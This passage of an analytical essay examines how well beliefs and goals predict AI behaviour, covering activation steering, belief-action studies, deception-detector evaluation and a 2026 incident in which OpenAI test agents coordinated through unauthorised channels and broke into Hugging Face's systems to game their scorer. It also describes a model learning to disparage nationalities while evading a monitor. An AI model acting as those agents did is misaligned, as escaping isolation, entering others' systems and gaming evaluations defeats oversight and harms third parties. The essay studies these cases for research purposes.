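*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a test on an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle game. The researchers trained probes to predict from the agent's activations which squares it would later step on, and from which direction. Each probe supplied *vectors*, lists of numbers that each represent a prediction such as "the agent will never step here". The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. When they added the "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector pointing towards the long route,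 the agent usually took the long route instead. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked less often, but still much more often than vectors from random probes.

Although the researchers chose the labels, they could not decide how the agent would respond to the vectors, so its response is evidence that it used these activations to plan its route. The test needs only one network, so it doesn't matter if another network plans differently. But the test concerns a plan rather than a goal, because the agent took a different route through the same puzzle.

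Adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour is called *steering*. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends it as a test of whether a probe has found something that causes behaviour. But *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, so successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the vector that was added. Similarly, pushing a mouse to the right makes it go right, but doesn't reveal where it thinks the cheese is. The paper asks for evidence that the model's later steps use the altered value in the way its label implies.

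For GPT-OSS-20B, evidence of this kind is weak so far. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a maze, recorded the model's activations, and copied them into the model as it worked on the original maze. In 456 runs that replaced a single layer, the model never changed its move. Replacing the maze text's activations at every layer did change the move, but that is close to showing the model a different maze. The single-layer replacements may have failed because the map is spread over many layers, or because the probe read information that the model doesn't use to choose its moves.

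In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) continued this work with the same model in a 9 × 9 maze with a key and a door. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 cases where the model stated a choice at an identifiable point in the text, it had almost always settled on that choice before stating it, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

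When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the model tended to choose the move that reasoning supported. Editing the model's activations during its reasoning had much less effect. This shows that the written reasoning can influence the model's choice, but not that the model represents the goal as the probes suggested.

Okcu and colleagues also used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued each position, and compared the moves with the best ones given its decoded beliefs. The moves fitted those beliefs and values better after reasoning than before, even though the model's decoded location had become less precise. But on positions left out of the estimate, the values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from poor value estimates. The gap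 is clearer in three cases where the model moved into a wall even though it had correctly answered, in response to a separate question, that the way was blocked.

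## Predicting language models by the beliefs and goals attributed to them

Predicting a language model's behavior from its beliefs works only if mismatches between belief and action, like the maze model's moves into walls, are rare. Several research groups have measured how common these mismatches are by comparing the probabilities a model gives with the decisions it makes. Their results differ widely, partly because some models are more consistent than others and partly because the groups define a mismatch differently.

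### One patient, three stances

Suppose someone describes a patient to a language model: a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no history of diabetes or high blood pressure. The person asks whether to screen him for chronic kidney disease, and tells the model to answer yes if the probability that he has it is at least 10%. Each of Dennett's stances offers a way to predict the model's reply.

From the physical stance, a model's reply is the result of a calculation on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. The weights and the prompt determine the probability of every possible reply, so no prediction could be more accurate than one calculated from them, but calculating it means running the model. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that no simpler theory of a large network is possible, so we can't use its success on some prompts to predict its replies to others.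 He compares such a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even if 120 answers are correct, the next could still be wrong. Networks have more structure than this comparison suggests, since researchers have found vectors that redirect an agent's planned route in a puzzle game.

From the design stance, the model is a text predictor that its developers trained further to act as a helpful assistant. We can expect it to write a few fluent sentences about the man's age and health, then answer in the requested format. If the developers trained it to be cautious, it may lean towards screening. This stance is less useful for predicting whether the model would change its answer if the prompt said 20%.

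In the intentional stance, we treat the model as believing something about the man's risk and wanting to do what the prompt asks. If it has elsewhere put his risk at 15%, we would predict that it recommends screening when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 20%. Attributing this one belief gives a definite prediction for every threshold, and each prediction could prove wrong.

### Sixteen questions about each case

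*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests predictions of this kind on nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads profiles of patients from an American health survey and decides whom to screen for kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who the secret werewolves are, and decides whether to vote against a certain player. In the third, it reads about two conditions in a social science experiment and predicts which will have the higher average result.

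They put 16 separate questions to each model about each case. Three ask how likely something is, and the model answers with a number, a point on a five-point scale or one of five ranges. One asks for a decision without giving a rule. The other twelve give a rule, in three different wordings with four versions each. For kidney disease, they are:

| Screen if the probability is at least | Cost of missing a sick patient, compared with screening a healthy one | Points won on a bet if the patient is sick (1 point lost if not) |
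|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | 2 |
| 20% | 4 times | 4 |
| 10% | 9 times | 9 |
| 5% | 19 times | 19 |

Someone who cares only about the average result would make the same decision on all three questions in each row. If the man's risk is 15%, the bet that pays 9 points gains 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, so the model should accept it. The bet that pays 4 points loses 0.25 points on average, so the model should decline it.

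Smolin and Wilder then gave each case a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to:

odds of a yes = [ (z ÷ (1 − z)) ÷ (t ÷ (1 − t)) ]^β

Here t is the belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β measures how sharply its answers change around that point. If t is 0.1 and β is 3, the model answers yes 80% of the time when its belief is 0.15 and about 10% of the time when its belief is 0.05. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any set of 16 answers, so the fit would be meaningless.

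They estimated t and β for each question on one set of cases. For each case in another set, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

### How well one number predicts

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability answers, and then the probability answers from the decisions. They measured success by *concordance*, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and *R-squared*, the percentage by which the predictions reduce squared error compared with always predicting the average answer. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R-squared between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, though their answers still tended to follow z weakly.

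Three harder tests withheld one of the three wordings, a whole domain, or both. In the first, an observer who had seen a model apply thresholds and weigh costs, but never bet, had to predict its bets. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate, with an R-squared of roughly 60% to 80%, though they were weaker for Werewolf when the observer inferred z only from the probability answers. Accuracy fell much further for less capable models, so an observer would need examples from each new setting.

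An observer may not need all these answers. For the best models, the probability a model states when asked recovers over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured by how far concordance exceeds 0.5. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86.

Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this difference and came closest to using the thresholds in its instructions. The results for one weaker model, Llama 3.1 70B, are less certain because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers, which left 63% of Llama's Werewolf cases.

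### What a belief has to beat

Dennett's lectern example showed that attributing a belief should give better predictions than the best simple alternative. Smolin and Wilder's R-squared compares their formula with a weak baseline, the average answer to each question. They also tried two more flexible versions of the formula, one with two hidden numbers and one with a less restricted curve between z and the answers. Neither predicted noticeably better, so one hidden number seems to be enough. But they did not test a predictor that makes no use of beliefs.

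For example, a statistical program could learn from patients' age and blood pressure which ones the model usually screens, and it might do well on kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder point out that their method also works in new domains, where such a program would have little relevant information. This is plausible, since a patient's age doesn't help identify werewolves, but they did not measure the difference.

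A thermostat would also pass part of the test. If someone sets its dial to 13 different temperatures, its thermometer reading, a single hidden number, predicts whether it turns on the boiler at each setting. The language models do more, because one hidden number also predicts their answers to differently worded questions, and the same formula works for patients, players and experiments. Dennett thought that each new connection like this leaves fewer other ways to interpret a system's states.

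A stronger reply from the design stance is that a text predictor trained on medical writing might continue the prompt like a doctor who put the man's risk at 15%. This leads to the same 16 predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the model holds the belief or imitates someone who does.

In Dennett's strategy, the observer works out what a system ought to believe from its situation. Smolin and Wilder instead infer the belief from the model's other answers, so a model that consistently rated the healthiest patients as the sickest could get a perfect score. The prompt supplies the goals, so the results reveal little about what a model pursues when it isn't given a goal.

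Every question in the study concerns a single yes-or-no fact, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work. There is reason to expect worse results on longer tasks, because *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update their beliefs roughly as Bayes's theorem requires at the start of a game with hidden information, but less well as the game goes on.

### Betting against a stated belief

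Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between belief and action. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting with a fair coin toss. The model has $100, and a betting market gives heads a probability of 25%. Since the true probability is 50%, the model should bet on heads. It should bet everything to maximise its average winnings, or a third of its money to maximise the average logarithm of its final wealth. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every version exactly right, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

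The researchers then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an AI company will reach a certain revenue. They first measured how confident the model was, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side its confidence favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models were inconsistent more than half the time.

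A model might reasonably treat the market's probability as evidence. But if it puts an event at 80% and the market puts it at 60%, moving part of the way towards the market still leaves it above 60%, so it should still bet on the event. The bets weren't random either, since the model's choices of side remained about 90% correlated when the researchers changed what it was supposed to maximise. Something other than the confidence the researchers had measured made the bets consistent with one another.

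Two other experiments gave milder results. Models that were given a search tool and told it was reliable generally used it more often on questions where they were less confident, but the connection was only moderate, and close to zero for some models. When a user told them an answer was wrong, models were somewhat more likely to defend it if they were confident in it. How well calibrated a model was hardly predicted whether it would act on its confidence (the average correlation was 0.17).

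Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations, and think both are probably partly right. Their methods may have failed to measure the confidence that guides a model's actions, or there may be no fixed confidence to measure. On a scale where 1 is perfect, consistency averaged 0.36 across the experiments where they asked the model for a number, 0.47 where they read the probability it assigned to a particular answer, and 0.61 where they counted how often it repeated an answer. The size of the gap between belief and action therefore depends partly on how the observer measures belief.

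This explains some of the difference from Smolin and Wilder's results, but they also used newer models and a more lenient test. Suppose a model refuses every bet at two-to-one odds unless it is at least 60% confident. By Pal's standard this is a mistake, because 40% confidence is enough to make the bet worthwhile. With t set to 0.6, Smolin and Wilder's formula would still predict the model's bets very well, even though the model doesn't use its beliefs as its instructions require.

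*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar mistake. When wrong answers carry a penalty, models often answer questions they should skip, even though their stated confidence helps predict which ones they will get wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and skipping scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

### Knowing more than the stated number

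Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test a model's stated belief without assuming what the model wants. Suppose a model says that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% risk of a disease, and recommends treating half of them. If 30% of those it would treat have the disease, compared with 10% of the others, its decisions contain information about the patients that its stated probability leaves out. An approximately rational agent that believed the risk was 20% for every patient would not show this pattern.

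The test's only assumption about goals is that the model's utility depends on its action and the patient's true condition, but not on anything else in the profile. Without this assumption, any behaviour would fit some utility function. In four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models had information their stated beliefs omitted, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

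Rational beliefs should also change correctly with new evidence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far language models depart from Bayes's theorem when they take in evidence. The models gave nearly Bayesian results when used in some ways, but seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb when used in others. This rule often led to better performance on tasks than exact Bayesian calculation.

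This can happen if the model starts from wrong probabilities, as Chen and colleagues conclude the models do. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of them and 10% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has a 50% chance of being sick. If a model assigns a 50% probability to a positive test in a healthy person, Bayes's theorem gives 17%. If the model instead answers 45% when asked directly, its answer is inconsistent with its other probabilities but much closer to the truth. An observer who assumed perfect consistency would wrongly predict that the model answers 17%, while one who assumed that the model knows some medicine would come closer to its actual answer.

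The results also depend on whether the questions come in one conversation or several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that they add up to 1, while stronger models mostly obey those rules within a single conversation. The models still failed to update accurately without a chance to reason first. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* found that, among models trained only to predict text, the updates of larger and more capable ones were closer to what Bayes’ theorem prescribes.

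### Preferences among 500 outcomes

Beliefs predict actions only when combined with desires. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for desires by giving 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and requiring them to choose the one they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

The researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then:

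P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one point higher than y and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more they resemble choices made from a single ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles in the models' preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense and do not merely repeat opinions from their training data.

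The low figure is good evidence against random or unconnected answers, but weaker evidence of desires, because any method that gives each outcome a single score produces choices without cycles. A program that always chose the outcome with the longer description would produce no cycles, yet nobody would say it wants those outcomes. A model might similarly rank outcomes by how favourably people write about them.

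How the researchers asked also affects what they could find. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. If it always picks the first option, the combined result is 50–50, which looks like indifference. Combining the answers is reasonable if the effect of order is only noise, but it removes one of the most predictable features of the model's behaviour. Forcing a choice also produces a preference where a model might otherwise have declined to give one.

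Most of these are preferences that the models stated. To test whether a stated preference is also a goal, one would have to check whether the model gives something up to achieve the outcome, and account for its abilities, as Everitt's experiments with blocks did.

### Which thing holds the belief

If someone says "The model believes the patient is sick", the belief might belong to the weights, which all of a model's conversations share. It might instead belong to an *instance*, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation, or to a *persona*, a character that the same weights can produce in many conversations. Smolin and Wilder trace these proposals to recent work by Chalmers, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, and by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

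They tested the first two with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about the question. It answered five separate times from the end of each piece, giving a probability each time. About half of the variation among the 25 answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

This figure covers only differences between answers to the same case, not differences between patients. For example, it would be one half if the average answer varied between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the answers after any one piece also had a standard deviation of 0.1. The same model, given the same patient profile, may settle on a higher risk if its reasoning happens to start by stressing the patient's age than if it starts with his normal body weight.

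In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's decisions from probabilities it gave after either the same reasoning that preceded the decision or different reasoning. Predictions from different reasoning were usually still better than chance, so instances of a model share some of their beliefs. Predictions from the same reasoning were generally better, sometimes much better, so an observer can usually predict what a model will do in a conversation more accurately by asking for its probabilities in that conversation.

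An instance of a language model may hold little beyond its text, as the game of twenty questions shows. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), researchers told a model to secretly choose an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it, and found that the object it seemed to have in mind changed during the game. This can happen without the model contradicting itself, because a player who never chooses an object can keep giving answers that fit at least one object, then name that object at the end.

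Murray Shanahan, a British computer scientist, had used the same game to argue that a chatbot is playing a role. If someone returns to the same point in the game several times and asks for the object, the model may name a different one each time. In his view, the model can continue as any of several characters who fit the conversation so far, rather than being committed to one character with one secret. An observer who attributes a secret choice to the model will predict its next answer reasonably well, because that answer must fit the earlier ones, but will be wrong about what it reveals at the end.

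Developers can also give a model a memory outside its weights. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses Smallville, a simulated town where each inhabitant is a program that stores observations and goals as sentences in a file and uses a language model to turn them into plans. One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the others, asked them what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little besides the goal connects these conversations. The goal belongs to the whole program, since the same language model also makes plans for inhabitants with other goals.

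### Lies, roles and changed minds

A deception detector can't be checked without examples that are clearly honest or clearly deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain that examples of deception are hard to label because testers need to know what the AI system believes and what it is trying to do.

Smith and colleagues distinguish three levels of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and would do something else if she expected a different reaction. Smith and colleagues are concerned with the third level, which they call strategic. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

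It can be hard to tell which level a model has reached. Researchers trained one model to summarise loan applications for a second model that decided on them. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say that only further tests could settle it. For example, one could change the monitor and see whether the summaries change too. Similarly, one could test whether a dog that whines to go out gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

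A different problem is that role play makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. Assistants are usually trained to be honest, so researchers often get false statements from them by describing a fictional situation. For example, a prompt might tell a model that it is a car salesman, that the car has been in a crash, and that it must make the sale. When a customer asks about the car's history, the model replies that it has never been damaged. The salesman in the story is lying, but the model may be doing what the prompt's author asked, like an actor saying false lines, without trying to make anyone believe them. Describing the model as lying and describing it as acting both predict this reply, so the reply can't show which description is right.

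A prompt can also change what a model believes. Testers often ask a model a factual question in a neutral conversation and compare the answer with what it claims under pressure. If the two differ, they may conclude that it lied. But Smith and colleagues found that some prompts seem to alter the belief itself, in which case the claim made under pressure was honest. Smolin and Wilder's experiment makes this more plausible, since even a model's own reasoning can change the probability it gives. A fairer test would measure the belief in the same conversation as the claim, for instance by offering the model a bet on the same fact. The role the model is playing might influence the bet too, however.

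Smith and colleagues consider some ways around these problems. Researchers could ignore a model's intentions and look only for statements it believes to be false, but they would still have to establish its beliefs. They could also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which Smith and colleagues think works for the models of 2025 but may not be enough for later ones.

### The dispute over mentalistic language

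Difficulties like these have led some researchers to object to words such as "believes", "wants" and "schemes". In 2025 the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read too many human traits into the animals. Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng accept that human terms are often useful for describing language models, but argue that relying on them can keep researchers from considering other ways to understand and improve the technology.

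Both criticisms are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. Their study uses predictions on new cases instead of anecdotes, which is much of what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Successful predictions don't show that "belief" is the best concept for the number Smolin and Wilder found, and a concept designed for language models might allow more predictions.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the most advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from the fact that these models appear to answer questions and make suggestions, which they take at face value. Answering a question seems to require knowledge, and knowledge requires belief. They reject the objection that a model is "just" a text predictor, because a low-level description of how something works doesn't rule out a mind at a higher level. One could also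 describe a person as just a collection of cells. But a critic who thinks that models only imitate answering questions will not accept the starting point.

Smolin and Wilder defend attributing beliefs to language models on the narrower ground that it helps people predict what the models will do. They note that people are inconsistent too, since the wording of a question affects their choices and the probabilities they give often violate the rules of probability. If such failures ruled out beliefs, people would have none. They also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

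Whether the sceptic is right depends partly on what a belief is, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare several theories. For an interpretationist, whether a system has beliefs depends on how well attributing them predicts its behaviour. Others, probably including most philosophers of mind, require an internal representation of what the system believes. On that view, Smolin and Wilder's predictions are at most indirect evidence of belief, and researchers would have to look at the model's activations. Eric Schwitzgebel counts a tendency to have certain conscious experiences as one of the marks of belief, so a system that behaves like a believer but has no experiences would be a borderline case.

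Even an interpretationist needs evidence on whether beliefs and desires explain these systems better than rival accounts do, and nobody has yet collected it. The rival account of the Smallville party is that a language model is continuing a story about a character who plans a party. For the kidney patients, it is that a text predictor is imitating a doctor. To compare the accounts fairly, someone would have to write down what the imitation account predicts for all 16 questions without first asking what the imitated doctor believes.

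## How to restate a claim so that the observer's part shows

Claims in everyday words, such as "the model wants to win", are often too vague to test because they leave out what the observer contributes, the hidden argument. One can make such a claim testable in five steps:

1. Write the claim down as a full sentence.
2. Name its hidden argument.
3. Change that argument and see whether the answer changes.
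4. State what stays the same.
5. Replace the claim with one that two observers could settle by a test.

The claim "this exam is hard" has a hidden argument, which is who takes the exam. First-year students find it hard and the lecturer who wrote it doesn't, but the questions, the time allowed and the proportion of first-year students who pass stay the same. Two lecturers who disagree about the exam can replace the claim with "fewer than half of the first-year students will pass" and check it against the results.

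If the answer doesn't change in the third step, the person may have named the wrong argument, or the claim may not have one. The restated claim is usually narrower than the original. For example, if the lecturer who called the exam hard meant that it was unfair, the pass rate won't settle whether it was.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

A dispute about motive is harder to restate. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. To pass a task, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a *flag*. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

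According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, the models inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions for ExploitGym, and went looking for secret information that would help them cheat. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentioned only the solutions. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a third on contract to it then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

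Wijk and colleagues' claim can be written as "the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked". One thing this wording leaves out is what counts as a motive. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took 100 agents from the hour in which the most agents joined the attack, and used an AI model to label the reasons each agent gave for joining. An agent could have more than one label. The model labeled 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks, so at least 86 had both labels.

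If any reason an agent gives counts as a motive, nearly all the agents had both motives and the two accounts don't conflict. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 of them and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The same transcripts therefore support both "nearly all of them wanted the answers" and "most of them were not mainly after the answers", depending on whether the observer counts every reason given or only the main motive.

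The list of possible goals is another hidden argument. A reader of one investigator's personal post for Planned Obsolescence commented that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. This fits both accounts, since an agent could study the scorer or look for solutions as a way to pass. But it predicts some choices badly. Several agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Some of them thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but at least one agreed to give up a very large remaining budget.

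Changing the definition of a motive or the list of goals doesn't change what the agents did. They entered systems that their tasks gave them no permission to enter, and many acknowledged this in their reasoning.

### Choices that would separate the two motives

As with the agent that ran past the coin, an observer can separate two goals by finding conditions in which they call for different actions. An agent that wants to pass its task might make these choices:

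| What changes | If it is mainly after the scorer | If it is mainly after the answers |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that Hugging Face has solutions but nothing about the scorer | Stays out | Goes in |
| It learns that Hugging Face has the scorer's code but no solutions | Goes in | Stays out |
| It becomes certain that its task has no solution | Goes in | Stays out |
| It finds both and has time to read only one | Reads the scorer's code | Reads the solutions |

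Some changes wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. If an agent had the right flag and learned that the scorer checked nothing else, it could submit the flag and pass. Both accounts predict that it would then stop, because it would have no further use for the scorer's code or the solutions.

The agents were in fact close to this position. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. (Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, says four hours.) But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to make the scorer accept a flag they already had.

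This is the best evidence for METR's judgement, because an agent that wanted only the flag had no reason to continue. It doesn't rule out an agent that wanted a worked solution that used the intended weakness and would pass the check. However, ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Many of the agents were already confident that their program was one of these, and they joined the attack even though a stolen answer key would have been no use to them.

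The labels are weaker evidence. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect them closely, and moving 16 of the 100 agents from one group to the other would make solutions the more common main motive. They also thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution, but it might also show how the scorer works, so looking for such records fits both accounts. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

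OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that it was also one of the models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell after they found nothing there about the scorer, as we would expect from the first row of the table if they were seeking the scorer. But early on 12 July a large proportion of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Activity would have fallen then whatever the agents wanted.

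A direct test would be to rerun the agents in a sealed copy of the environment, with a harmless stand-in for Hugging Face, and make the changes in the table one at a time. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes changing the prompt or the environment as by far the most effective way to check an explanation of a model's behaviour. In one case, it traces a deception by DeepSeek R1 to an apparent wish to be consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up for it. The paper warns that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. For example, if testers tell an agent which files Hugging Face has, the agent may conclude that the testers expect it to get those files.

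Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down, and even OpenAI's researchers could no longer access it. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but only about 5% of the agents used it, and it might have behaved differently. The agreed scope also excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR thinks investigators should ask both questions, and estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

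The restated claim is "if these agents had learned that Hugging Face had solutions but nothing about the scorer, most of them would have stayed out". Two people who disagree about whether AI agents really want anything could still agree on how to test this claim. The evidence so far makes the claim likely for agents that thought their tasks were impossible. For the others, it is close to a guess, because a worked solution would have solved their problem too.

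### When the charge of projection goes wrong

People can also dismiss a claim as projection when they should restate it. The label is easy to apply loosely, as the LessWrong forum discussion *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?* shows. The person who started it and some other people had tried to collect examples and found essentially two, taste and probability. Readers then suggested many more.

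In one psychology experiment, a puppet called Mary sees a sweet under box A and then leaves. Someone moves the sweet to box B, and very young children say that Mary will look in B. The right answer depends on what Mary has seen, which the children leave out. One reader tried the experiment on a three-year-old, who confidently gave the wrong answer.

Other suggestions weren't examples of the fallacy. One reader mentioned people who see a friend's expensive gadgets and assume he is rich, when he has just chosen not to buy a car. They guessed wrong about his spending, but his wealth is a fact about him and not about them. Another reader suggested Descartes's argument that there is thinking, so there must be a thinker, and was told that this argument is valid. A third confused the fallacy with the *typical mind fallacy*, the assumption that other people's minds work like one's own.

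One reader gave a good example of the fallacy, in which a gambler who knows nothing about baseball gives each of two teams a 50% probability of winning and concludes that 50% is a fact about the teams. But the reader then added that the "actual probability" was most likely something else, which repeats the gambler's mistake of leaving out whose information the probability depends on. For Jaynes there is no actual probability, only the probability given the information of the gambler, a sports reporter, or someone else.

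People often misuse the idea by calling a claim a projection and stopping there. In the same discussion, a reader said that the labour theory of value, which bases a product's value on the labour needed to make it, was a projection because things have value only to minds. Someone replied that Marxists use "value" for the necessary labour itself and "use value" for what the reader meant. Calling the theory a projection had not shown whether it was right about anything. A better next step would be to restate part of it as "goods that take twice as much labour to make sell for about twice the price", and then look at prices.

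It is also a mistake to call something unreal because it is relative. Peanuts are dangerous to some people and harmless to most, so "peanuts are dangerous" has a hidden argument, the person eating them. A cook would be wrong to take the allergy warning off the menu for that reason, because the danger to a customer with a severe allergy is real whatever the cook thinks.

Other properties are the same for every observer, and the charge of mind projection doesn't apply to them. Suppose a lorry weighs 12 tonnes and a bridge can carry 10. In pounds, the figures are about 26,500 and 22,000, but the lorry is still 20% too heavy. The bridge's strength doesn't depend on which units the driver knows. A driver who objects that people invented the tonne has mistaken the unit, which an observer chose, for the whole claim.

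The most dangerous misuse is to treat harmful behaviour as harmless because "goal" is only a description. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) doesn't settle the agents' motive, but it reports that in July they communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Hugging Face had the same damage to deal with whether the agents wanted the scorer's code, wanted the answers, or were only programs producing text and wanted nothing.

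The description still matters for preventing another attack. If the agents were after answers, keeping solutions off other companies' servers might remove their reason to attack. If they were after the scorer, that would do little, and telling agents exactly how the test will score them and removing the impossible tasks might work better. A developer who refuses to attribute any goal to the agents has to choose between these measures without a prediction of what the agents would do next.
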